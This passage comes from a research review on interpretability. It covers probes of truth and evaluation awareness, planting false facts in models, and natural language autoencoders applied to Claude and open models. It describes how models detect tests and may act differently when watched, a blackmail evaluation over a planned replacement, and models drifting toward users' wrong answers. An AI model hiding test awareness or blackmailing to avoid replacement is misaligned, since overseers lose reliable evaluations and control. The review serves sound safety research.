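If a relevant premise raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80 and random letters raise it to 0.65, the error is 0.5. For the probe in the table, the average error with random letters was 1.04 on science questions and 0.99 on pictures, so random letters moved the probability about as far as relevant premises did. Unrelated premises gave errors of 0.90 and 1.11. The probe could still be accurate on average because the measure ignores direction, and shifts from random letters can cancel out across many sentences. Training the probe on text with premises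 reduced the errors to between 0.52 and 0.72.

Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both better than chance and insensitive to context. They also found signs that training a model as an assistant makes it rely more on what the text presents as true. Whether the text affirmed or denied a premise mattered more in the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo model than in those of the base model.

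Steering showed that this context effect is part of the model's own processing. Moving a premise's activation from "true" towards "false" in Llama-2-13B lowered the readout for hypotheses that the premise supported, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the readout for hypotheses that the premise contradicted. But every prompt ended by calling the hypothesis "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe read that word. The experiment therefore concerns a judgment already expressed in the text, which is easier to find than an unrequested one.

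*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) draws the same distinction between being correct and being supported by a passage. According to *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026), that paper found that probes trained on plain facts also work on answers and summaries based on a supplied text. Testing with false passages would be more informative, because an answer supported by an accurate passage is also correct.

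Adarsh and colleagues measured how far context rotates the truth direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a passage about it, and took the difference between the activations that led to true and false completions as the truth direction. In the early layers, the directions with and without the passage were almost at right angles. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, but they never coincided.

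The rotation was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. In Llama's last layer, such passages rotated the direction 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text. Passages that agreed with the model's knowledge rotated it at most 2.5 degrees further than irrelevant text, and in some comparisons about 10 degrees less. However, a rotation alone is compatible with all three readings.

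### Conversations that reverse the readout

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a long conversation can also make answers that looked factual to a probe at the start look non-factual by the end. The main model was Gemma 3 27B from Google. The researchers asked it yes/no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the factual one, then added up the differences to get a margin. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on whether sound travels through a vacuum, that question contributes 5. A negative total means that the probe scores the wrong answers higher overall.

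The first test was a game of "opposite day", in which the user asks for reversed answers. After a few exchanges, the margin on unrelated science questions became negative. This could be label aliasing, because in normal use the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, with the real answer as the label. They used this more robust probe for the conversations below.

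| Context | Probe's verdict on questions about the topic |
|---|---|
| Replayed conversation, written with another model, about the model's consciousness | Reverses |
| The same conversation with Gemma's own replies | Reverses in a similar way |
| Replayed role play in which the model praises the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god | Reverses |
| The same role play, followed by a turn in which the model criticises its earlier replies | Moves back substantially, but not above chance |
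| Script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious | Switches back and forth with the side the model is playing |
| Science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun | Hardly changes |
| Story about a language model of the same name becoming conscious | Changes somewhat, much less than in the conversations |

Replaying the two conversations did not disable the probe, since the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. Gemma's accuracy in answering questions about chakras fell from 77.8% without context to 0% after the role play, while its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 95%. After the consciousness conversation, its accuracy on questions about its own consciousness fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. The correct answers to some of these questions are debatable, so the chakra result is clearer.

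The contrast Lampinen and colleagues observed between facts on the topic and general facts also counts against a simple explanation. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, truth directions develop because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. If that were the only cause, a conversation full of false claims should lower the model's confidence in every fact that follows, including facts about sound, but the observed effect was much more selective.

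Steering became unreliable too. Pushing along another direction at the token just before the answer made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. The same push still favoured "Yes" after the consciousness conversation, but it made "No" more likely after the chakra role play. A developer who had tested the intervention only on the consciousness conversation would have missed this reversal.

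The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. If that trend continues, today's much larger models would show a stronger reversal, although three sizes from one family are thin evidence. The study also used only a few conversations. Because it always posed a question before reading the activations, it can't show how the model would have represented the same claims if no one had asked about them.

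### When the model keeps its answer

A readout can also drift in an ordinary exchange with no role play or new information. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked models trivia questions and trained a probe on their activations to predict whether the first answer was correct. Tran then froze the probe and applied it to the model's next answer, after the user had replied.

In one condition, the user only asked the model to answer again and not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its mistake on 81 questions. Nothing in the exchange made these answers more likely to be true, yet the probe's output rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure comes from probes that were not trained on those questions. The output rose by a similar amount when the user agreed with the wrong answer.

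The probe's output also rose, by 0.64, when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. It fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model ends up with, whether or not that answer is true. The probe also became worse at detecting truth after users argued for wrong answers, with its AUROC for correctness falling from 0.848 to 0.649.

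Two checks weigh against other explanations for the rise. It was just as large when the model repeated its answer word for word, so new wording did not cause it. When asked directly whether its answer was true, the model gave "true" almost the same probability as before, an increase of 0.012 on the same kind of wrong answers. If the model had become more convinced, that probability should have risen more.

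The finding may be specific to certain models, though. On held-out questions, it appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Llama-3-8B, but not consistently in the other four models tested. The experiments also did not include steering, so it is unknown whether the model uses the information this probe detects. Tran points to related work by Sarkar and colleagues, in which two language models solved a task together and one model's assertion could shift the other's representation of whether a claim was true.

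### False facts in the system prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to change a model's beliefs. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for example that a test is real use. An existing method trains the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat one false fact as true, but every new fact requires another training run. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained a single model on documents about many facts, each preceded by its fact inside a "facts" tag. They wanted the model to accept whatever the tag contains, including facts it has never seen.

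To check whether the model internally treated such facts as false, they used the J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. The figures below come from the end of the tag, before the user has written anything.

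| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |

The first two rows are some of the best evidence for an unrequested assessment. No one has asked the original model anything, yet words for falsity appear when the fact is false and almost never when it is true. These words also appear without the tag. For simple false statements from Marks and Tegmark, the count was 1.46 inside the tag and 1.74 when the statement stood alone in the system prompt. However, the model had no competing task, so these results don't show that it would notice an error while translating.

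Training a model to accept tagged facts nearly eliminated these words. The model may no longer treat the facts as false, or training may have moved the information to where a lens fitted on the original model could not detect it. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens on each trained model and got the same result, with a difference of at most 0.004 between false and true facts. This rules out the simplest version of the second explanation, in which a refitted lens would detect the information.

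But the J-lens measures what a model is disposed to say, and this model was trained to write documents that confirm the tagged fact. That training could remove the disposition to say "false" without changing the underlying assessment. A truth probe trained on the new model, with real-world truth as the label, would be a stronger test, but the study does not include one.

The model's behaviour suggests that its acceptance of the false facts depends on the tag. In the researchers' chosen training set-up, the model did not assert the false facts when the tag was absent, so it had not lost the correct ones. When users objected twice, it still upheld the tagged fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about a single fact resisted objections better. Acceptance also extended somewhat beyond the tag. For untagged false statements in the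 system prompt, the count of falsity words fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34.

Sutradhar and Roger then added a second stage of training that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning where it came from. Under pressure, the resulting model more often gave up facts that had more falsity words (a rank correlation of −0.37). This relationship was absent before the second stage, so a low count of falsity words is only weak evidence that a model will keep asserting a particular fact under pressure.

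### Telling the three readings apart

The three readings predict different results in experiments that researchers could run on the same conversation.

| Experiment | The model's belief changed | The signal follows the text or role | The direction changed its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the role play or switch sides | The readout mostly stays | The readout switches quickly | Either is possible |
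| Train a new probe on real-world truth in similar conversations | It fails on the affected facts | It works, and the old probe tracks the role's version | It works, and the old probe tracks something else, such as the expected answer |
| Steer along the old direction | The effect on answers stays the same | The effect stays the same | The effect weakens or reverses |

The first experiment suggests that the conversations did not change the model's beliefs. In the scripted argument, the readout alternated with the side the model was playing, and one self-critical turn undid much of the chakra shift. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play. Their results with stories fit that interpretation, because a model that answers a question after writing a story is still speaking as the assistant, whereas in the chakra conversation the assistant itself had made the claims.

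In the opposite day experiment, one direction could separate factually correct answers from incorrect ones under both the ordinary and the reversed instructions. The model therefore still represented the factually correct answer, and the original probe had been measuring something closer to the expected answer. No one has run the equivalent test for the second experiment, the chakra role play. It would require training a probe on many other role plays, always with real-world truth as the label, and testing it on one it had never seen.

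There is some evidence that a model can represent both versions at once. Schouten and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2024) with short stories in which a character may be mistaken. Linear probes could decode both whether a belief was correct from the character's point of view and whether it was correct given everything the story had revealed. Both are truths within a text, so the experiment doesn't show that the model also still represents real-world truth, but it makes this more plausible.

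The results of the third experiment differ from case to case. The reversed effect after the chakra role play suggests that at least one direction had changed its meaning, while steering on premises worked as expected. Tran's result also fits the third reading best, because the user had offered neither facts nor a role to play, and the model's stated judgment hardly changed. In the conversations about chakras and consciousness, the signal seems most likely to have followed the role, though its meaning may also have changed. The case for a real change of belief is strongest for models trained on false documents, but even there it rests on behaviour and on the words a model is likely to produce.

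For the story about Paris, the answer probably depends on who makes the claim. If the story is clearly fiction and the user later asks where Paris is, a probe would probably still mark "Italy" as false. If the assistant has spent several turns playing a guide to an Italian Paris, the probe could well mark "Italy" as true. The evidence for the sentence inside the story is only indirect. Ying and colleagues' probes also worked on claims about well-known fiction, but those claims did not contradict geography.

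A developer's choice of labels can influence whether the truth signal follows the world or the conversation. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to measure this influence. It labels fictional statements first as not true and then as true, and checks which other statements no longer count as true.

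## Do models register that they are being tested?

A model's judgment about whether it is being tested is the clearest case of an assessment the task does not request, because hardly any prompt requires it. For example, a model can identify a compound from its NMR spectrum without knowing whether the question comes from a laboratory or from a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Judging truth, by contrast, is part of some ordinary tasks, such as checking a report.

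Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, but the prediction may fail if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and the model's written output is a poor guide to it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

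Evaluation awareness is also harder to measure than knowledge of facts. A researcher can look up where Riga is, but knowing where a prompt came from does not show whether the model took it for a test. Asking the model does not settle this, because a question about testing is itself a sign of a test, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*.

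### The first probes

Nguyen and colleagues looked in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for information about whether the model is being tested. They used six sets of contrasting examples and came to prefer one that contains questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each with two possible answers. At each of the model's 80 layers, they built a probe by subtracting the average activation at answers that indicate real use from the average at answers that indicate a test. To score a new prompt, they measured how far each token's activation lies along the probe's direction and averaged the results.

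Nguyen and colleagues mainly tested their probes on 400 short texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half typical of tests and half typical of real use. Several later studies use the same texts. The best probe from each training set had an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.829, and the one they preferred scored 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, ranking the texts by length scored 0.584, and counting special characters scored 0.598. They conclude that the probe learned something meaningful about evaluations. But two crude measures of style are a weak control, and Noël later found that surface form largely separates the two classes in the commonly used test set. The probe scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same texts to pick the best of 80 layers.

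They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that test for deception, none of which asked the model whether it was being tested. The probe classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as test-like, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of a set called AI Liar. This could mean that safety tests look artificial to the model. However, the probe also responded to ordinary users' maths questions when they resembled benchmark problems, so it may have been detecting a prompt's resemblance to a test.

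Some probes for unstated awareness of testing are trained on prompts that explicitly ask for the assessment. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) trains one for the reasoning model QwQ-32B on 280 of the SAD texts, with an instruction before each text to guess whether it comes from testing or deployment. The paper balances the order of the answer options so that the probe cannot rely on the letter A or B. But because the instruction comes before the text, the probe learns from an assessment the model was asked to make.

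### Size and depth

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law. The study measured how far each AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranked the cases backwards at 0.3 counted as much as one that ranked them correctly at 0.7. It also left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size.

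In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models from three families and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, the best probe's AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In six Qwen 2.5 models, it ranged from 0.690 to 0.792 without a clear trend. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with one billion parameters. When Manek asked that model to classify the same texts, it got 51% of its usable answers right, which is about chance.

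The best layer moved from near the end in small Qwen models to near the beginning in large ones. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly. In the 14-billion-parameter model, though, the score of 0.754 can only reflect which tokens the texts contain, not an assessment by the model. Its best layer was the first of 48, and Manek read the residual stream before that layer's attention step, when the activations are just the vectors for individual tokens and no information has moved between positions.

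In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran probes on 35 open models. The highest AUROC was 0.86, again in the one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the median best layer was 46% of the way through the network. Steering three Gemma and Qwen models along the probe's direction at a single layer changed how well they could tell tests from real use by at most 0.017 AUROC.

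Steering at three layers at once had much larger effects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model labelled every deployment prompt in SAD as an evaluation, and its results on two other tasks also changed. Steering along random directions had none of these effects, so information along this direction can evidently influence the model. However, the probe scores were uncorrelated across models with how well each one classified transcripts when asked (a rank correlation of −0.11), so they were a poor guide to what models could report.

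### Before and after fine-tuning

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau asked when in training the distinction between evaluation and deployment appears. They built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six open models they tested (7 to 49 billion parameters), the probe at the best layer separated evaluation from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

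Two of the models were from the Olmo3 family, whose developers publish checkpoints from each training stage. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, improved the separation, and later stages changed it little. The probe directions after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 and 0.83 with those of the two base models. This fits the idea that predicting ordinary text already teaches a model to distinguish exam questions from other writing, and that learning to act as an assistant sharpens the distinction.

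It is less certain that the distinction is about testing. The test set consisted of 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 100 from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The researchers repeated the measurement with ten different samples. They acknowledge that the two sources also differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the probe is unlikely to detect such features because the prompts in each training pair matched in style and content.

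That reply is only partly convincing. Matched pairs control the prompts used to find the direction, but other features of new prompts may also move activations along it. If the model represents the phrase "AI evaluator" similarly to formal or artificial text, the probe will score MASK prompts as evaluations even if the model has not registered a test. Random directions separated the sets less well, which rules out arbitrary differences but not this kind of overlap. At several layers, particularly in the Olmo models, the AUROC also fell below 0.5, meaning that the probe ranked the real conversations as more test-like than the benchmark, which should not happen if the direction represented recognition of tests throughout the network.

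The models Heidari and colleagues studied rarely wrote about being tested. A judge model gave at least 93.9% of each model's replies the lowest score for stated awareness. The probe's scores for individual prompts correlated only weakly with the judge's (rank correlations below 0.19 in absolute value), and in four of the six models random directions did as well or better. Steering along the probe's direction towards "evaluation" nevertheless made some models mention testing more, raising the average judge score in Qwen3-8B by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

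### Does the probe detect a test or the look of one?

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates a prompt's purpose from its format and compares two probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ordinary probe was trained on benchmark questions and real user requests of matched length. The "paired" probe was also trained on user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and on informal text from a test. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

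| Prompts | Ordinary probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed the ordinary probe's output, so the probe was responding to structure such as answer options rather than to formality.

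The paired probe may only have learned to tell the sources apart, although Devbunova concludes that it learned the underlying concept of an evaluation. The rewritten requests keep their original topics, and the dialogue lines are shorter than the other prompts. It is also hard to see how a model could know that the opening line of an everyday dialogue belongs to a test, so a probe that classifies all such lines correctly is probably detecting a feature of the dataset.

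It is also hard to call the 94.5% an error, because a model that takes a multiple-choice question for a test is making a sensible guess, even if a user wrote the question. Evaluation awareness concerns what the model takes the prompt to be, but the label records only where the prompt came from. Nayan and colleagues asked 32 models to classify Devbunova's prompts, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts. The models' stated judgments therefore seem to depend on format too.

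Nayan and colleagues also rewrote SAD texts and found that a probe trained on the originals still scored at least 0.98 on the rewrites, although the accuracy of one Gemma model's stated answers dropped from 57.5% to 33.8%. They argue that the representation survives changes that disrupt the answer. The result makes it unlikely that the probe relies on exact wording. But a paraphrase keeps the topic of the original, so a probe that had learned which topics occur in tests would also score well on the rewrites.

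### Turning an activation into text

A probe needs labelled examples, and here the labels are the problem. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, and training works as follows:

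1. The model reads some text, and the researchers save one activation *h* from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, the activation verbalizer (AV), receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, whose usual vector the researchers replace with *h*. The AV then writes a description *z*, made up of a few short passages.
3. The second copy, the activation reconstructor (AR), stops at the layer that *h* came from. It reads only the description and produces its own estimate of *h*.
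4. Training adjusts the AR to bring its estimate closer to *h*, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the AV for descriptions that make a close estimate possible.

Both copies learn to reduce the same reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underset{h,\; z \sim \text{AV}(h)}{\text{average}}\;\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation:

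$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{average}\;\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is the proportion by which the NLA reduces the error from guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so a few lines of English captured most of the variation in an activation.

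The loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. When training started from plain copies of the model, the AV wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This initial training gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty kept the AV's writing close to the style of the summaries.

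Descriptions of activations are useful for studying unrequested assessments because nobody has to ask the model about testing or decide in advance to look for it. If a description mentions an evaluation, the idea came from either the activation or the AV.

### What the NLA found in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA during the pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. A grader model then checked whether any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers checked the grader on 186 descriptions and agreed with it 97% of the time.

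The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) of Anthropic staff using the coding tool Claude Code. Both conversations were about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as a rough noise floor. The grader flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The model wrote this in more than 5% of transcripts in only one evaluation.

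A transcript counts as aware if a single description out of 50 mentions a test, so small error rates add up. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false mention, the share of flagged transcripts would be:

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

A rate just above 5% is therefore weak evidence. With 2 of 50 transcripts flagged, the true floor could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their measure is not calibrated and works best for comparing evaluations.

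The researchers could not check the descriptions against what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect its belief. They first steered the model at every layer, along the difference between its activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a matched control. On all six evaluations, steering towards testing raised the NLA measure and steering away lowered it, even where the model never mentioned a test. The increase is not very informative, since the researchers had added the information that the descriptions picked up. More informatively, the decrease shows that the original descriptions depended on something along that direction.

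In another experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run an NMR in the lab and wanted to know which isomer they had. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These experiments have the same problem as the probes. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark format would respond to steering and rewriting in the same way as a belief about being tested. The chemistry rewrite removed the answer letters and exam style along with the signs of a test. Some of the descriptions that the grader counted as showing awareness also refer to format. In one, a coding problem is "consistent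 with swebench task format", a reference to a well-known programming benchmark. Recognising a benchmark by name is a form of evaluation awareness, but it need not include any thought about who is watching or why.

### The blackmail case

In one simulated evaluation, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The evaluation tests whether the model will use the affair to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, while an NLA description contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

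Across the whole evaluation, however, the NLA measured less awareness than the model stated. This is partly because the responses ran to thousands of tokens, and a random sample of 50 will often miss the short passage where the model mentions a test. But the descriptions did not express awareness even at tokens right next to such a passage. The method therefore missed many cases on the one evaluation where the model's own words provided a check, so a low NLA score is poor evidence that a model has failed to recognise a test.

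Reading more tokens would help only in part, and it takes a lot of compute because each activation requires a description of about 500 tokens. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text before describing them. In Qwen3-8B, this made it easier to find signs that the model knew it was inventing records, because those signs appeared throughout the invented passage, but harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of the reply. If awareness of a test appears at only a few tokens, averaging would probably dilute it too.

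### Invented details

NLA descriptions also contain false statements. One description, generated for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings by other means.

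Readers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they have no such way to check a claim that the model suspects a test. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction loss doesn't provide one either, because a description only has to identify an activation, not explain what it does. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the AR to estimate the activation, the second could be false without raising the loss.

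Bazzani and Mossing's results support this argument. Reconstruction kept improving throughout training, but after the first 100 rounds the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written. A short final phase of training, in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, made the claims about the text substantially more accurate. It is unclear whether claims about the model's thinking improved too, since no judge can verify them. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

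There is better evidence that the descriptions can identify states that affect behaviour. In a toy experiment, the system prompt contained a formula rewarding even numbers, and the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although it appeared in the NLA descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, passed both versions through the AR and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at one token. This made odd answers much more common. The state was therefore involved in the choice, though Šekrst and Geld note that it could be a representation of the instructions and not a belief about them. The behaviour was also fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

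### A model built to provide ground truth

To test such methods properly, researchers need to know for each prompt whether the model believed it was being tested. Donnelly and colleagues tried to build a model that reveals this. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about X100, a fictional series of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model used the sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether to do so. They then trained it on examples edited to remove this reasoning but keep the sign.

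The finished model rarely wrote about being tested, except on capability benchmarks, where it still did so in up to 20% of cases. With a system prompt identifying it as an X100 model, it used the sign on 99.7% of questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench and in 14.8% of WildChat conversations, which other studies count as real use. Adding a statement to the prompt that the interaction was an evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, and adding that it was not one lowered the rate below 1% on every dataset shown. The sign therefore depends on more than format, but without such a statement the model responded to the cues of exam questions and not to those of a suspicious request.

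Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations, using tools built on the original model. Besides probes and the J-lens, they tested activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. The table shows AUROCs just before the model begins reasoning. The first column scores a direction built from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, and the other columns show the best version of each tool.

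| Prompts | 16-pair direction | Best probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat conversations | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH reasoning tasks | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No tool worked reliably on all four sets. The BBH scores are also misleading, because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The best version of each tool was chosen from 10 probes, 22 J-lens readouts or 18 oracle readouts, so the medians are probably a little high. The best oracle readout still had a median of 0.580 with its special training switched off, so that training added little.

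Leaving BBH aside, the 16-pair direction performed no better than chance, whereas Heidari and colleagues obtained scores above 0.7 by comparing WildChat with MASK. The two studies used different models, but the probes also had different tasks. Heidari and colleagues' probe could succeed by telling two datasets apart, while Donnelly and colleagues' had to separate prompts within one dataset, where differences in style are much smaller. This strengthens the suspicion that the earlier scores depended heavily on style. Steering along the 16-pair direction still changed how often the sign appeared, from 5.0% of HarmBench requests to 40.8% when steered one way and 0.2% when steered the other.

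The tools may still be able to read evaluation awareness even though they failed to predict the sign. The second training stage kept only benchmark prompts on which the model had used the sign and WildChat prompts on which it had not, so it may have taught the model to associate the sign with benchmark format. Training the model not to mention tests may also have moved the information to a place where tools fitted on the original model could not find it. The result also comes from a single model with one training recipe. Donnelly and colleagues did not include an NLA in the comparison, so the results for Opus 4.6 still lack a check of this kind.

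## Do models register a user's intent, traits or the harm in a request?

Suppose a user writes, "How can I open door lock when key is lost?" A model reading this might register that the user is probably not a native English speaker, that they want to get into a flat, and that the same instructions would help a burglar. These are assessments of the user's traits, the user's intent and the potential harm in the request.

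A model needs some idea of what the user wants in order to help, so intent is almost always part of the task. Harm is relevant to any assistant trained to refuse some requests, even if no user asks for a safety check. But a trait such as the user's native language doesn't affect the answer to a question about how a lock works, so registering it anyway is much better evidence of an unrequested assessment.

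### Who is writing?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA descriptions reveal traits of a user that the context only implies, such as gender or occupation. The descriptions did mention such traits and became more informative as training went on. However, when a description says the user is a nurse, the activation may have contained only information about night shifts and a hospital ward, from which the NLA inferred the occupation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they expect a single activation to leave less room for such inferences than a whole text would.

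In their November 2026 follow-up, Bazzani and Mossing studied authors instead of users. They collected 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 passages from books written between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by people from nine native-language groups, leaving out documents that gave the answer away. They asked Qwen3-8B to name the trait, using 32 wordings of the question. The model received either the document or NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random places in the document.

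With almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it worked from the descriptions of its activations than from the document itself. Since the model computes those activations from the same document, it probably works out something about the author while reading but makes poor use of it when asked. The comparison somewhat favours the descriptions, because the model received eight for each place, or 32 to 64 per document, which gave it many chances to find a useful hint.

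More capable models may have less of this hidden knowledge. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both worked from the documents alone. Age was harder for Opus to infer than the other two traits, and improving the NLA did not reveal more about age in Qwen3-8B. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about age.

Nobody asked the model for these traits while it was reading, but Bazzani and Mossing chose them because they could help a model predict the next word. An author from 1750 will keep using the vocabulary of 1750, and a learner who leaves out articles will probably leave out more. A stricter test would check whether a writer's native language can still be decoded while the model counts the commas in an essay.

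### An English question and a Russian answer

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the user had written only in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate. In one transcript that ended with a Russian reply, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka" in the user's message. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word does not seem to explain the switch.

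They found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions referred to the language of the coming reply long before the reply began, and almost never to other foreign languages, so the NLA was not mentioning languages at random. Some descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language.

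This discovery makes the assessment look more relevant. Training had made the user's native language part of the task, because guessing it was a good way for the model to predict the replies in those faulty examples. The guess still doesn't benefit a user who asks for help in English.

The model may also have represented only the language of its upcoming reply, not a belief about the user. Frequent references to Russian would fit either explanation, and the researchers did not use steering to distinguish them. All five transcripts ended in a switch, so they don't indicate how often a model infers a user's native language but still answers in English. Such cases would be better evidence of an unrequested assessment, because the inferred trait would not have affected the language of the reply.

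### Concern before the reply begins

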